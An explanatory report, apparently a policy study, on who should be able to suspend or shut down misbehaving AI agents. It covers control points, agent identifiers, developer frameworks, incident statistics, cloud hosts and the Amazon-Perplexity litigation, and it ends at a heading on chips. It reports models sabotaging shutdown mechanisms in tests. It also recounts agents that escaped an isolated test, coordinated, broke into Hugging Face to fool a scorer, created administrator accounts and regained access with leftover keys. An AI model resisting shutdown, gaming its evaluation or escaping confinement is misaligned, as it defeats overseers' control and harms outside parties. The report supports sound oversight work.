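# Who should have authority to suspend or shut down a misbehaving AI agent

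## Where a running agent can be stopped, and how to tell whose it is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as browsers, code and accounts, with little human supervision. A chatbot that gets a fact wrong misinforms its reader, but an agent may act on the same error by deleting the wrong folder or paying the wrong supplier, and may keep doing so while nobody is watching. This raises the question of who should be able to halt an agent. Here, a halt means any measure that stops an agent, either temporarily (suspension) or permanently (shutdown).

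There are four candidates for the authority to stop an agent. The developer is the company that trained the agent's model. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The third group is the outside businesses the agent depends on. These are hosts, usually cloud companies, whose computers run the agent's program or its model, and gatekeepers, the websites, platforms and payment networks the agent must go through to do its tasks. The fourth is government, which can order any of the others to act. One company can fill several of these roles.

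Being able to stop an agent is different from being entitled to. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies have handled stopping machines from escalators to AI, Perez (2026) separates the technical means of interruption from the authority to use it. Perez also asks what evidence should set off a halt (the trigger) and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. In one documented case that Perez recounts, a stranger with no right to stop an agent changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A regulator, by contrast, may have the legal power to order a halt but no access to any of the machines.

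### Six points of control

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a separate, ordinary program, which reads that text and turns it into actions. If the model writes a request to send an email, nothing happens until the program, which holds the password to the mail account, sends it. The model and the program usually run on servers belonging to different firms. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt the agent, but does not claim that the list is complete.

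| Point of control | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program, which may retry, pick another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud host | The model, for everyone else who uses it; the program too, if it starts again elsewhere |
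| The model's servers | Developer | The program, with requests to its tools already sent |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything the agent has set going outside the building |

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a chain of restaurants and starts ordering far too much. The developer can stop the model from producing more output, but orders already in the program's queue still go out. The deployer can revoke the agent's login at one wholesaler, but the program may order from another wholesaler where it has an account. If the cloud host shuts down the program's server, the deployer's recovery software might start a new copy on another machine. Perez thinks the usual image of a "kill switch" is misleading because no single halt stops all of this activity.

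The points also differ in how much else is shut down along with the agent. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that nearly every level offers both a narrow and a broad option: an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and can block one internet address or many. Broader options cut off service to more people who have no connection to the agent.

Controls outside the model are preferable because models sometimes resist shutdown. In tests by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's. Those situations were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown roughly 16% of the time,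 among the lowest rates for the kinds of misbehaviour it measured. Still, asking a model to stop depends on the model complying, while revoking a password or closing an account acts on the program whatever text the model produces.

Who controls the first and fourth points depends on the kind of model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer can stop supplying it but cannot take existing copies out of use, so whoever is running a copy controls both points.

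Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He called a global cutoff almost impossible, and even a local one works only if defenders know where the system is running.

### What a halt leaves behind

Stopping an agent at any of the six points does not undo what it has already done. Sent messages, completed payments, calendar entries, database changes and placed orders all remain. Reversing them takes separate action by whoever holds the records, and some of those people will not know that anything is wrong. Tasks the agent has scheduled and instructions it has sent to other services can also keep running after it stops.

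Halting an agent abruptly can also do harm. Perez compares it to shutting down a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat and pressure under control and a sudden cut can cause the release that the operators feared. Machinery standards therefore distinguish cutting power immediately from making a controlled stop and then cutting power. Halting an agent halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another may leave both unusable. Cutting the electricity can destroy logs that investigators need. Stopping an agent that has been running a service people depend on also does not restore the service. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and capacity takes days to return.

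### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of agents attacked a company that did not know whose they were. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be isolated and with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full ability. No customer was using these agents, and most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI adds that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often deployed agents misbehave, but much better evidence of what happens when somebody has to stop them.

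Some of the agents reached the open internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

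Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it still did not know which model was driving the agents. It might have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model with no safeguards. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it had nobody to ask to turn the agents off.

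The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its own data. On 19 July an alert pointed OpenAI's staff to strange activity in their research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service, and told Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its intruder. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies realized only then, four days after the public disclosure and a week after the break-in ended, that they were probably looking at the same event.

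OpenAI then had to act at several points. On 20 July it blocked the test from running, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to pass messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and cut the research environment's outbound network access. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the model files. On 25 July the company stopped all training and running of the prototype and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed.

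That took nine days, even though one company was both developer and deployer and ran the research environment itself. Where separate firms hold those roles, it would probably take at least as long. OpenAI had also passed up an earlier chance. On 27 June its responders traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and to agents passing messages. Staff had the ability and authority to stop the run, but those on call wrongly advised that there was no need.

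Ending the first agents did not remove their tools. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found digital keys and code that the earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Wijk and colleagues also found that many of the runs had ended on their own by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, so part of the decline in the attack did not result from anyone's decision to stop it.

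### What an identifier would hold

Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone ordering a halt needs to know, including where the incident is coming from, who controls the relevant mechanism and how to reach them. Hugging Face had none of this information. Three papers led by Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose ways to make it available.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) sets out three measures: identifiers that show whether an agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which agent; real-time monitoring; and activity logs. Unlike a watermark, which is a hidden mark in text or images, an identifier also covers what an agent does with outside tools and services.

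*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an identifier that attaches to an instance, roughly one user's session with one system, because two sessions on the same model can behave quite differently. The identifier is a string with one part for the system and one for the instance. It is linked to attributes, and the paper tentatively suggests starting with three: a document describing the system, a record of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this one or that it created. In high-stakes settings, the ID might also include the user's identity, perhaps visible only to the authorities.

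In the paper's example, an agent that gathers shopping and media recommendations presents its ID to every service it visits, then malfunctions and begins flooding discussion forums and overloading sites. Each site blocks the agent and uses the ID to notify the company that runs it for its user. After several complaints about the same ID, the company investigates and can shut the agent down and tell the user. Without an ID, a site can cancel the agent's access key or block its internet address, but the agent can carry on at the next site, and nobody can see that the complaints concern a single agent. If one agent creates dozens of others to make scam calls, an investigator can use the links between parent and child agents to trace any of them back to the original.

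*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems to support the label. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it, much as a licence plate ties a car to its registered keeper. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Separate channels for agents would let a website block them in an emergency while people continue to use it. Incident reports would collect what victims and other agents have seen. Rollbacks would void an agent's actions where possible, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. They would not help with physical harm, and they might make developers and users careless if somebody else bears the consequences.

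Identifiers in the form proposed probably would not have helped Hugging Face, since these agents got in with other people's credentials and had no reason to present their own. The two companies found the connection by comparing details of their incidents, and a shared place to send such details might have saved days. Some laws now require developers to report incidents to the state.

### Identity schemes in 2026

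Several bodies took up agent identity during 2026, and most of the work is at an early stage. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes it as a recurring theme at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. It came up in the group responsible for OAuth, the standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another; in a group on how programs prove their identity across different systems; and in an exploratory session on tracing what agents do under delegated authority. Flanagan remarks that much of this involves old, unsolved problems that agents raise again at greater speed and scale.

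At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed in October with principles for building one in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Both are blog posts and are not binding. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa said in August that US federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

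Industry groups and companies have begun their own schemes. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presents Know Your Agent Operating System, an open framework meant to work across the protocols that agents use. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, describes an Nvidia platform that combines controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports on efforts by GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, and by the FIDO Alliance, which sets sign-in standards. McConvey points out that identifying an agent does not establish what its owner has authorized it to do.

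*AICID* (2026) provides the clearest example of an actual record, though in a narrow field. It describes a working prototype that gives AI contributors to scientific papers a permanent number and a public page. The page lists the agent's name and type, the base model and its version, the human operator linked to it, and its published work. The operator is the useful entry for a victim. But the register is meant for authors who want credit, which is no reason to register an agent that is doing damage.

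### Forged, missing and unwanted identifiers

Forgery is the easier problem, at least in principle. Chan and colleagues distinguish three attacks. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, which encrypted connections address, or invent an ID and attribute it to a reputable company, which digital signatures address. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, but existing standards can bind an ID to a particular output so that it does not transfer to another. None of these measures prevents theft, and a stolen ID could put the blame on an innocent user who lacks the expertise to contest it. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

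Missing identifiers are a harder problem. A person who runs an open-weight model on a private machine has no intermediary company to issue an ID. The 2024 paper suggests a free automated service, modelled on the one that issues security certificates to websites, but this helps only those who want an ID. Services could refuse or slow down agents without one, but they would first have to tell agents from people, and the puzzles websites use to do this have become unreliable. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, concentrated on large payments and contact with real people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. For agents on private machines, which no company is in a position to watch, they would rely on incident reports from those who deal with the agents. But a victim of an anonymous agent may have little to report that anyone could follow up.

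Agent IDs reduce users' privacy. An agent that works for one person for months leaves a trail across every service it visits, and an ID links that trail together much as cookies do for web browsing. Thieves would like to steal the list matching IDs to users, and governments might demand it. Chan and colleagues note that less anonymity can deter whistleblowers and expose people to harassment, and they conclude that binding agents to named people will not suit every use. Having an intermediary hold the names reduces the exposure, but the paper does not settle who has the authority to ask for them or on what grounds.

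The case for agent IDs is weakest on incentives. An ID is useful only if others recognise it, so the first companies to adopt one bear the cost and get little back. HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, is a hopeful precedent. It spread without central enforcement once browsers began warning people about sites that lacked it. A few large platforms could apply similar pressure to agents. They could also offer faster service on a channel reserved for agents with IDs, although this would become less attractive as agents get better at using ordinary websites. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, is a less encouraging precedent. A seal that is easy to get attracts the companies that most need to look respectable, and one study that Chan and colleagues cite found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than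 those without the seal.

Even a genuine, honestly presented ID only tells victims where to send a complaint. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that official guidance leaves the victims of rogue agents dangerously exposed. The ID proposals do not fully meet that objection. Chan and colleagues concede that the company running the agent could ignore the complaint. Victims can then block the agent from their own services, but it continues to operate everywhere else.

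## Leaving the decision to deployers and developers

Complaints about an agent naturally go to the company that runs it, the deployer, and there is a good case for letting that company decide what to do. The deployer knows what it asked the agent to do. A wholesaler might mistake an order for two tonnes of flour for a malfunction, but the restaurant chain that deployed the agent knows whether it is opening a bakery. The deployer also gave the agent its passwords and spending allowance, so it can withdraw both without asking anyone. The model's developer knows less about any one task but has many customers, so it may notice when agents at fifty unrelated firms start making the same mistake. It can then change or withdraw the model for all of them, which no single deployer can do.

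The deployer's view of an agent is limited, though. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies principal-agent theory, which economists and lawyers use to study people who delegate work (principals) and those who do it for them (agents). He treats the AI as the agent and its user as the principal. Principals usually know less than their agents, and Kolt argues that the same holds for AI. A firm may not be able to tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job well and honestly. The law requires human agents to disclose facts that matter to the principal, but nobody has a reliable way to establish what an AI agent "knows".

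Instructions are also vague. Kolt gives the example of an agent told to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000. The agent must decide which site to use, what deals to make and which customers to pursue. If it then does something alarming, the deployer must decide whether it exceeded its instructions or followed them too closely. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, reports another of Kolt's doubts: the rewards, penalties and supervision that keep human agents in line may not work on AI agents. If so, controlling AI agents depends more on being able to switch them off.

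### OpenAI's division of duties

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), proposes duties for each party. The developer broadly sets what the model can do and how it behaves. The paper splits the deployer's role between a "system deployer", who builds the product around the model and connects it to tools, and a user, who starts a particular agent and gives it a goal. A restaurant chain that buys its purchasing agent from a software firm would be the user.

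In the main example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the system deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let the agent spend money. Even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each party can therefore blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want society to agree on what a prudent party in each role should do, and they want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, though they do not settle which one.

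They are more definite about shutdown, which they call a critical backstop. A user should always be able to stop the agent entirely or stop one kind of action, for instance by revoking its access to a bank account. The agent should not be able to interfere.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task takes preparation. Suppose a user turns off an agent that is arranging a meeting of five people and has sent two invitations. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent should have prepared a fallback beforehand, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. This is easy enough for a meeting, but they concede that for longer and more complicated tasks the fallback might itself need an agent to carry it out, and somebody would have to be able to stop that agent too.

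Agents can also start other agents to do parts of a job. Stopping only the first agent would leave the others running, so the paper proposes that the original user should be able to stop all of them. It leaves open how a system deployer could guarantee this.

Some users will be unwilling or unable to stop an agent that is harming other people. Shavit and colleagues would therefore also give the system deployer and the data centre operator the means to stop it, and suggest that either could bear some responsibility if it failed to stop serious harm when it could have. They recognise that companies might abuse this power to police harmless activity, and ask what restrictions should apply, but propose none.

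### A plan for pulling a model

The ability to stop a model is of little use if nobody has decided when to use it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out a plan for developers, borrowed largely from cybersecurity. The plan applies only where the developer controls access to the model, so it excludes open-weight models.

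The plan gives developers many options short of shutdown. They can block one user or a group, limit how many requests the model accepts per hour, remove a feature such as web browsing, or forbid high-stakes uses. They can also cut off everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, for whom losing the model might be more dangerous than keeping it. Shutdown itself ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

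O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages. In preparation, the developer identifies what could go wrong, sets the triggers for a response, names the decision-makers, and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. Monitoring means testing the model after release, watching its use, and passing serious alerts to the decision-makers. Execution means restricting the model and warning customers and government agencies. Recovery means finding the cause, fixing it, and testing the fix before restoring service, though some models should never be restored.

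In one of their hypothetical cases, a model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for a task of its own. Users mark more and more answers as unsatisfactory, and when the rate passes 3%, an automatic rule cuts off all but essential customers. Those customers keep getting strange answers. By five in the morning, the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the system, but the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The team's leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without further approval. The team discovers only afterwards that the model did the hacking.

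The leader in this story needed only permission to act before understanding the problem. O'Brien and colleagues also mention the cord on Toyota's assembly line that any worker can pull to stop production. But permission is not enough. OpenAI's staff had it two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and did not use it.

Banning an account is the mildest of these measures and the simplest to carry out, but its effect is limited. O'Brien and colleagues note that disabling an account does not recover a dangerous pathogen design that the user has already obtained and shared. Developers can identify their paying customers fairly easily, but not the people who use a model through someone else's app. Attackers can also break into the accounts of approved customers, and banned users can switch to an open-weight model, which they can run without an account.

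A later IAPS report, *AI Agent Governance* (2025), assigns training a model to behave well mostly to developers, but external limits on an agent, including shutdown, mostly to deployers and to the firms whose tools and infrastructure the agent uses. It differs from the 2023 paper partly because the two address different problems. The 2023 paper is about dangerous models, which a developer can withdraw from all users, while the 2025 report is about agents acting through bank accounts and websites, where the deployer and the service provider can block a particular action without withdrawing the model. The 2025 report describes the measures it lists as largely untested.

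### What developers have promised

The 2023 white paper offered recommendations to the whole industry. OpenAI's own commitments since then concern halting development. According to Perez, the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework commits it to halt further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework relies on confinement and restricted permissions against a misaligned model, and does not provide for interrupting a model already in use.

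OpenAI came close to applying the rule in August 2026. It reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued.

Perez found the same gap at the other developers. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to delay developing or deploying a model in some circumstances. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company withholds a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Neither covers a model that is already running. Microsoft's more general 2022 standard comes closest. It requires teams to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long that would take to reach everyone, but it also doesn't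 require them to build the capacity to interrupt a system.

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Developers who sign it commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, even one already on the market, if they do not find its systemic risks acceptable. However, each developer decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

### What happened in recorded incidents

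Companies can stop a system without having promised to. Perez looked at how often anyone does, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed in advance, judged the hard cases personally, and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

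In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Companies' own decisions were therefore the most common kind of stop, and they still account for only 6% of all the incidents.

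In 340 incidents, a means of stopping the system was available but nobody used it. In another 241, something did stop the system, so an available stop worked or somebody used it in only about two in five cases. Perez counts a legal power as an available stop, so the 340 may include failures by courts and regulators as well as companies.

In the remaining 632 incidents, a stop was possible but something was missing. In 506 of these, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used for years to predict whether defendants would reoffend, despite documented inaccuracy and racial bias. Its vendor could presumably have withdrawn it at any time, but nobody could make the vendor do so. If COMPAS is typical, the owners in many of the 506 incidents were also free to stop and carried on.

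However, the figure of 506 depends heavily on Perez's decision to classify harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Reliable screening of such content is also not technically feasible, and someone who gave that more weight would classify many of these cases as technical instead.

Autonomous systems show the opposite pattern. They account for 35 of the 632 incidents, and in 30 of those the technical capacity to stop was missing. But 15 of the 30 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents. A car that doesn't detect a lorry in time needs better sensors, whereas someone can already stop a purchasing agent that orders too much flour by revoking its password. Six cases are too few to conclude much about software agents.

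The study has other weaknesses. The database contains only reported incidents, and prevented harms are less likely to be reported, so the true share of malfunctions that nobody stops is probably below 80%. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some classifications are also hard to reconcile. Perez counts it as a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian, but not when a shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child. Even with many such errors, the overall rate of stopping would still be low, but the finer breakdowns might be wrong.

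### Judging one's own case

A company that decides whether to stop its own agent has a conflict of interest, because stopping costs it money. O'Brien and colleagues list the consequences for a developer: lost revenue, customers who leave for a competitor, damage to its reputation, and legal claims if its contracts did not allow for an interruption. A rival whose model has the same fault may keep running it and gain those customers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect developers to invest too little in methods for stopping their agents, or to set too high a threshold for using those methods.

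Developers have a stronger financial reason to keep a misbehaving model running when many businesses depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, when few businesses could have come to depend on either. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies have built into their products is much more expensive. Deployers face a similar financial pressure before anything goes wrong. Shavit and colleagues point out that using a second copy of a model to check everything the first one writes could double the running costs, so deployers who compete on price have a reason to skimp on monitoring.

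These arguments are about incentives and do not show how often companies hold back for financial reasons. Lost sales cannot explain OpenAI's missed chance before the break-in, since no customers were involved. Outsiders could have misread the evidence too.

The best argument for leaving the decision to companies is that outsiders know less and act later. Hugging Face, for example, could not identify whose agents were responsible until a week after the attack. Some failures end before an outsider could act. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in under an hour. Perez, who wants stronger public powers, accepts that courts and agencies are weak against harms that unfold too quickly for them to gather evidence.

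This is a convincing argument for letting the company act first, but a much weaker one for giving it sole authority, because an outsider's slowness matters less when an agent has been misbehaving for a month.

Some of the financial pressure could be removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contracts that expressly permit emergency restrictions, exceptions to guarantees of uninterrupted service, and penalties for companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model. Developers could also pool the cost of withdrawals, as shipowners do with large losses at sea.

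The most useful precedent for deployers and developers may be the COVID-19 vaccine trials, which separated the decision to stop from the decision to restart. When a participant fell ill, either the manufacturer or an independent safety board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. A manufacturer could therefore stop at once on little evidence, but it could neither restart on its own judgement nor keep the trial going if the board wanted to pause it. The drawback is that restarting can be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials, and an AI company that expected similar delays might hesitate to pause at all.

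## Cutting an agent off from outside: cloud hosts, websites, payment networks and chips

Outsiders have to act when an agent's operator is unknown, or can't or won't stop it. All three can be true of the same agent. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, rents a few servers from a cloud company, and sets up an agent to resell concert tickets for profit. Weeks later, the agent starts logging in to strangers' accounts with passwords from an old data leak and buying tickets on their saved cards. The victims don't know whose agent it is. The owner may have lost the login to the servers, or may have noticed the extra income and chosen not to look into it.

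The model's developer can't stop the agent, because it runs on a copy the developer doesn't control. That leaves the cloud host, the ticket sites, the banks and card networks, and in theory whoever controls the chips or the electricity. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend the least disruptive measure or combination of measures that will end the incident. They expect that an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require broader measures and more coordination than a criminal using a commercial model.

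### The cloud host

The cloud company hosting an agent is usually the outsider best placed to shut it down. The ticket site can see the internet address the logins come from, and public registers show which cloud company holds that address. That company can look up which customer was using the address and shut down that customer's servers without affecting anyone else's.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments should build on this position. Hosts would protect AI systems from theft and attack, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify customers' identities and the general nature of their work, and restrict customers who break the rules. Other industries already do similar work for governments. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks must look for money laundering. One of the paper's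 examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that spreads itself from machine to machine, as a computer worm does.

A host has billing records and basic data on how its customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think it could probably tell from these whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the work takes. It can't check finer details, such as what data went into the training, without access to the customer's code and data.

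This is enough to find a company training one of the most powerful models, but it does little to catch the ticket agent. A few servers running a model look much the same whether the agent is paying with its owner's card or a stolen one. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. The host would probably learn about the ticket agent only when somebody complained.

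Governments could make hosts look more closely at what customers store, but much of it is encrypted. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) finds that if the US government forced hosts to decrypt this data, or to build the means of doing so, it would raise significant constitutional concerns under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fourth, which limits searches. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest, but this needs more research.

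A cloud host can act on a complaint without a new law, because cloud companies' standard terms generally let them suspend accounts used for fraud or break-ins. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical controls, rates suspending accounts and limiting a customer's access to chips as feasible now. But the terms that allow a suspension don't require the host to make one, and it may prefer to wait for better evidence.

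Suspension also achieves little if the owner can open another account under a false name, which is why Heim and colleagues emphasize identity checks. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for hosts to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have put the checks into effect. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the scheme to domestic customers, but only those using computing power on the scale of the leading AI companies, so it still would not have covered an American renting a few servers for a ticket agent.

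Hosts also have mixed incentives. A host that cuts off the ticket agent loses only a few servers' rent, but it could lose much more by cutting off a major AI company. Heim and colleagues note that several of the largest hosts either develop advanced AI themselves or have close partnerships with companies that do. Microsoft, for example, would have had to judge its own partner if OpenAI's agents had misbehaved on its servers.

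An agent's owner can avoid a strict host by moving to a country with looser rules or buying hardware, so Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. Still, renting out computing power gives a government more lasting control than selling chips does. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that export rules govern a chip's first destination but don't directly control where it goes next, whereas a host can restrict access by location for as long as the customer is renting.

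### Websites and payment networks

While the host is deciding, the ticket sites can try to block the agent themselves. The easiest way to recognise an agent is by its user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself to each site it visits. A site can refuse any program whose string names an unwanted agent, but this works only on agents that identify themselves accurately. For the rest, the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recommends software that detects automated behaviour, limits on how many requests a visitor can make, and barriers such as logins. The ticket agent already has working passwords, so it may get past all of these if it clicks no faster than a person.

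Banks and card networks see the card, the seller and the amount, and they can decline a purchase that looks wrong for that cardholder or cancel the card. They can do this without knowing whether an agent is involved. But each block protects only one cardholder, and the agent keeps running and can try another card.

Websites can also shut out agents that are doing what their users want. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over such an agent, the optional Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on the user's behalf. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating it. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and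 block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that order on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the federal law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that its user is the one who accesses Amazon. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the user's computer and never contact Amazon's computers directly. The judges also worried that a broader reading of the law could make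 criminals of people who merely use an AI browser. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically correct. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the court said that keeping the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

The ruling would probably not protect the ticket agent's owner. Ropes & Gray stresses that the ruling depends on how Comet works, and that the court did not decide how a different design would be treated. The ticket agent contacts the sites directly from a rented server, and the account holders never agreed to this. The ticket sites' difficulty is finding the owner so they can sue.

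Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The court had noted that Amazon could still enforce its own terms of service, and Amazon followed that suggestion in an amended complaint of 21 September, which relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed.

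The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. But Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which is a commercial objection. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity had already argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show users more advertising.

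Amazon could have both motives. An agent that handles passwords carelessly endangers the customers who chose to use it, and Amazon may notice the problem before they do. But a shop with its own AI assistant also gains by declaring a rival's unsafe. A website that competes with an agent will therefore tend to block too much. A cloud host will tend to act too little, because it loses money when it cuts off a customer.

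A wrongful block by one website does less damage than a wrongful shutdown by a host, since the agent can still work elsewhere. This is less true when the block comes from Amazon or from a card network that most shops rely on. It seems reasonable to let gatekeepers block any agent at once when they see signs of theft or damage. A permanent ban on an agent that users have authorised is harder to justify without an outside check on the reasons.

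### Chips that need a licence

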